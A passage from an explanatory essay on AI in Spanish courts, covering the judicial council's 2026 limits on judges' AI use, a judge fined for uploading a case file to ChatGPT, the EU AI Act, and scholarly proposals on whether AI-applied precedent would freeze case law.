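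The judicial council's instruction of 28 January 2026 adds limits, which apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026) summarises. AI may not take judicial decisions, assess evidence or interpret and apply the law on its own. Judges may use only tools that the justice administrations or the council provide, and may not enter court data into any others. They may include generated text in a ruling only after validating it critically, completely and personally. The summary lists no exception for repetitive cases, so the fully automated judgments that Nieva Fenoll accepts would apparently break the instruction.

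Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a judge has really thought before signing. Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026), in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association, worry that assistance may turn into delegation without anyone noticing. Piñeiro Vilas wants judicial independence to include "cognitive independence", the judge's actual ability to form a view. Nieva Fenoll similarly warned in 2022 that judges who merely supervised an algorithm might become mentally lazy.

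The council soon had such a case. A provincial court judge had uploaded the case file to ChatGPT, used it to draft a judgment and forgotten to delete his questions from the final text. The official in charge of the disciplinary case proposed a fifteen-day suspension and a €501 fine, while the public prosecutor wanted no sanction. According to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026), the disciplinary commission decided by a majority to fine him €1,000 for revealing case information outside official channels, but found that he had used ChatGPT as an aid and not as a substitute for judging. ZOL FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* notes that the provision behind the fine does not mention AI.

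The commission therefore punished the judge for the leak, not for borrowing the reasoning. This seems lenient, since a judge who leaves his own prompts in a judgment has probably not checked it very carefully. It also means the case offers little protection against petrification, because a judge who copied a draft from an approved tool would reveal nothing to outsiders.

The EU AI Act makes a distinction similar to Nieva Fenoll's. It treats systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts, as high-risk, but not those that do purely administrative work, the Blavatnik School of Government explains. High-risk systems need human oversight and good training data, and the people affected must be told that AI played a part in the decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission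 proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for courts. In May 2026 The Portugal Post described the rules as arriving in phases through 2026 and 2027.

His demand for open algorithms has advanced further in public administration than in the courts. In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ordered the government to give a non-governmental organisation access to the source code of a program that decides who qualifies for help with electricity bills. The 2023 decree does not require courts to disclose that AI helped produce a ruling.

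Spain also has no express procedural rule on what happens to a judgment if the judge improperly used AI to produce it. El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a forum for jurists published in November 2026, asks whether such a judgment is valid. A bill on AI governance has been before parliament since June 2026.

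## Could AI strengthen precedent without freezing it?

Nieva Fenoll dislikes binding precedent even in courts that use no AI. Two other Spanish professors think courts will need more of it if machines are ever to decide cases well. Neither writes about petrification as such, but both would keep human judges to change the law, so their plans are a good test of his fear.

### Patterns and rules

Statutes leave much unsaid, and lawyers fill the gaps by interpretation. Aguiló Regla (2024) recalls in *Notas sobre inteligencia artificial y decisión judicial* that this was a major obstacle for legal software in the 1980s. Programmers could not leave the gaps open, but if they filled them they seemed to be tampering with the law. Machine learning gets round this by finding patterns in how judges have applied a statute. Translation programs similarly find patterns in existing human translations, so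 nobody has to write rules for turning one language into another.

Such a program works from rulings, not directly from the statute. Aguiló Regla, who teaches philosophy of law at the University of Alicante, concludes that countries like Spain, whose legal culture centres on legislation, will have to accept that judges make legal rules too. That change may be smaller than it sounds, because judges in civil-law countries already rely on case law constantly, whether or not it counts as a source of law (Gascón Abellán, 2022).

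But the program finds only patterns, which are facts about how judges tend to decide. A rule is a standard that makes a decision correct. A pattern can help someone predict a ruling, but only a rule can justify one. Aguiló Regla expects that a program studying how Spanish judges assess whether an accused person is dangerous would find a mixture of criteria. Some would be correct applications of the law, and others would predict the result merely because they recur. The program would use them all, because for a machine, predicting, recommending and deciding involve the same statistical inference.

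This distinction states Nieva Fenoll's fear more exactly. In the worked example, the 80 past rulings for reading A are a pattern, and a tool that proposes A because of them treats the pattern as a rule. The distinction also suggests a remedy, which is to require the tool to rely on a rule that a court has justified. One well-reasoned Supreme Court ruling for B could then outweigh all 80 rulings for A.

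The difficulty is that software would have to separate the *ratio decidendi*, the general rule on which a judgment rests, from everything else the judge wrote. Aguiló Regla considers this extraordinarily hard, given the quality of Spanish judgments, and suspects that AI will reveal a great deal of arbitrariness in how courts cite case law. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, but even an excellent one cannot extract a rule that the court never made clear.

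### Three demands on precedent

Aguiló Regla thinks AI can help courts meet three demands that make the use of precedent rational:

1. A court that has set a precedent must apply it, distinguish the new case or overrule it. To distinguish or overrule, it has to show that there is a legal problem which simply applying the precedent would not solve.
2. Courts that follow precedents build up lines of case law. Each line consists of a rule and its justified exceptions, and every exception is itself a new precedent.
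3. Courts should use accumulated experience to make judging simpler. A precedent turns today's hard case, which existing rules do not resolve, into an easy one for later judges.

Nieva Fenoll does not explain what AI would do for each. Presumably it could warn a court when it is about to contradict its own precedent without giving reasons, collect the exceptions to a rule, and decide the easy cases. None of this has to freeze case law, since courts may still distinguish and overrule precedents. He reserves those steps for human judges because, he argued, machines could not weigh values. The judges would take the hard cases and maintain the doctrine that the machines apply, through appeals or some other mechanism. Models can now draft a reasoned argument for a new exception, so the better reason today is that changing the law takes a court's authority, which a program lacks.

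However, a hard case can look easy. The enforcement against Mohamed Aziz did, because clear rules covered every step. But it was hard by Aguiló Regla's definition, which includes cases where a rule exists but applying it as it stands would be unjustified. A program that sorted cases by whether a rule covered them would have classified it as easy. Appeals would not correct every such error, because not everyone appeals.

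Nieva Fenoll has not replied to these notes in any known text, but his other work suggests where he would agree. In 2018 he too imagined using AI to defend settled precedents, with the high courts ruling only when they had something new to say. He would probably object that Aguiló Regla counts too many cases as easy, including bitterly contested claims that a settled rule covers. Nieva Fenoll would automate only truly repetitive cases, so he would presumably want a judge to hear those claims.

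Nieva Fenoll's plan to collect judges' real reasons through questionnaires may also carry a risk, given Aguiló Regla's distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. A judge's fear of being overturned may explain a decision but does not justify it, and a system that learned from such answers could turn that caution into a rule. Engineers would need to separate explanations from justifications before using the data.

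### A human court to maintain precedent

In *El juicio y el prejuicio por la máquina*, Bonet Navarro (2023), a professor of procedural law at the University of Valencia, complains that most jurists compare the most complex kind of ruling with the extremely weak technology of the time. They become so pessimistic that some think no machine could ever decide a case. He called the technology of May 2023 embryonic, and AI's progress since then supports him on this point, though better technology does not settle who should have the power to change the law.

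He accepts much of what the critics say about prediction. He offers a formula that lawyers could use to estimate the risk of losing at first instance:

Risk of losing (%) = (1 − a × b × c × d) × 100

The four scores, each from 0 to 1, cover the claimant's facts, the defendant's facts, the support in the law and other circumstances. A claimant who scores 0.9 on all four still has a 34 per cent risk of losing. Such an estimate helps people decide whether to sue or settle, but Bonet Navarro thinks it is far too uncertain to serve as a judgment. He also rejects deciding a case merely by comparing it with earlier ones, partly because laws and their interpretation change. A month earlier, Nieva Fenoll had rejected ChatGPT-style judgments for a similar reason.

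In *Reflexiones sobre el precedente en la futura decisión automática*, Bonet Navarro (2023) describes the system he considers most feasible. The machine establishes the facts from the evidence, works out their legal significance and applies an interpretation that a human court has already chosen. He calls the result "deferred human justice", since people have made the essential legal choice beforehand. Precedent would then matter even more than it does now, because the machine would depend on it.

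He proposes that a high court of human judges keep precedent "unified and dynamic", revising interpretations when legislation or society changed and supplying new ones where none existed. Anyone who wanted a change would have to show that the outcome harmed them and that case law needed to be created or modified. The high court would hear genuinely new questions at first instance. The AI system would decide most other claims, generally as the only instance, although human judges would still review criminal convictions. Bonet Navarro opens the later chapter with a Peruvian law that already handles precedent in a somewhat similar way. Under that law, the supreme civil judges meet in plenary to set precedents, which bind every court until another precedent changes them.

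This answers the fear of freezing, and in more detail than Aguiló Regla does. A new interpretation would also apply immediately to every later case. But the high court might seldom learn that a change was needed, because a single machine applying one set of interpretations would create far fewer contradictions than lower courts do now. A party challenging settled doctrine would therefore have hardly any recent rulings to cite in support.

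His plan for introducing the system is weaker. AI would at first propose rulings for judges to approve, then take over as it became clear that they approved most of them. But judges may approve a proposal because they have come to rely on the tool, as in the worked example, rather than because the proposal is good. Courts would learn more by comparing the AI's proposals with rulings by judges who had not seen them.

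Bonet Navarro cites Nieva Fenoll's 2018 book and 2022 article but not the warning of April 2023. All three came out before Bonet Navarro's two works, so Nieva Fenoll's reply again has to be inferred. He would probably welcome the human high court and refuse to let machines decide contested claims. He would also ask who controls the software. Nieva Fenoll imagines an executive who wants to corner the housing market by manipulating the algorithm that handles evictions. Evictions slow down, small landlords give up and sell, and the executive's company buys their homes cheaply before speeding evictions up again. No court has changed its interpretation of the law, so a high court that only maintained precedent could miss the manipulation. Both jurists would give the people who build the system guarantees of independence like those of judges, which should help a little.

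### When AI only drafts

Perich Sene and Sanchez Perez argue that tools that only help judges write can also fossilise doctrine. A model trained on past rulings tends to propose solutions that fit them. If judges use it routinely, the same arguments recur and the dominant doctrines become entrenched. The two writers accept that following precedent is part of the nature of a legal system, but they worry about a judge who follows it because a program has marked every departure as improbable and so made it look like a mistake.

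This is very close to Nieva Fenoll's argument, even in its vocabulary, but they do not cite him in their notes or bibliography. They also give no example of a court where case law has fossilised.

Perich Sene and Sanchez Perez recommend adapting models to changes over time, training them continually and controlling their sources and updates more strictly. They also want people to be able to trace what the system does and to watch for new laws and drift in doctrine. These measures should help a tool keep up with changes that courts have already made, but they do less to start new ones. Supervisors who look for drift will find none if case law has frozen, and continual training on rulings that the tool helped to write would strengthen the feedback loop. Strict control of sources could prevent that if it meant labelling those rulings.

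Judges at Barcelona's provincial court have piloted AI4Justice, a Catalan project for repetitive disputes, to draft appeal decisions. An appeal lets one court correct another, but if trial and appeal judges came to use the same drafting tool, a losing party might meet the same reasoning at both levels. Spanish rules require that the judge be able to edit or replace the whole draft, but this only helps if the judge is willing to do so.

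Nieva Fenoll would presumably agree with their diagnosis but find their conclusion too cautious for routine work. They insist that AI may assist a judge but never replace one, whereas Nieva Fenoll accepts almost total replacement in repetitive cases.

### Who may depart from precedent?

Aguiló Regla observes that every developed legal system has some way of preserving earlier solutions, so that no judge starts from nothing, and of unifying them, so that like cases are decided alike. Nieva Fenoll wants the same in cases about unpaid debts. The disagreement is over disputed questions of law and who may reopen them.

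Under Bonet Navarro's plan, that power would belong almost entirely to the high court. Precedent would then bind more tightly than it does among human judges, who can defy even a formally binding precedent and so force a higher court to respond. A machine would always follow precedent, so the high court would lose the few cases that give it a reason to reconsider.

Spanish litigation over floor clauses, which stop the interest on a mortgage from falling below a set rate, suggests why those few cases matter. These disputes are so repetitive that AI4Justice covers them. In 2013 the Spanish Supreme Court struck down floor clauses that banks had not made clear to borrowers, but let the banks keep what they had collected before its ruling. Courts in Granada and Alicante asked the EU Court of Justice whether that limit was lawful, and in December 2016 the EU court held that it was not (case C-154/15).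 A machine that applied the Supreme Court's doctrine would have refused every claim for money collected before the 2013 ruling. The Supreme Court itself might then have had to ask whether its own limit was lawful.

Nieva Fenoll would let any judge who hears a contested case depart from settled doctrine. The drawback is unequal treatment, since two people with the same claim may get different rulings in Barcelona and Seville until a higher court settles the question.

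Courts could reduce that drawback, because judges can decide similar cases the same way even when they disagree about the law. A national system could send a few hundred randomly chosen cases a year to judges who had not seen the machine's answer, though none of these jurists proposes this. If the judges preferred reading B in 60 per cent of 400 cases, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, small enough to show that most judges had turned against A. They could give an opinion without deciding the dispute, so the parties would be treated like everyone else. A clear majority for B would oblige the high court to take up the question. This would detect a change of opinion among judges, but new arguments would still have to come from lawyers and judges working on particular cases.
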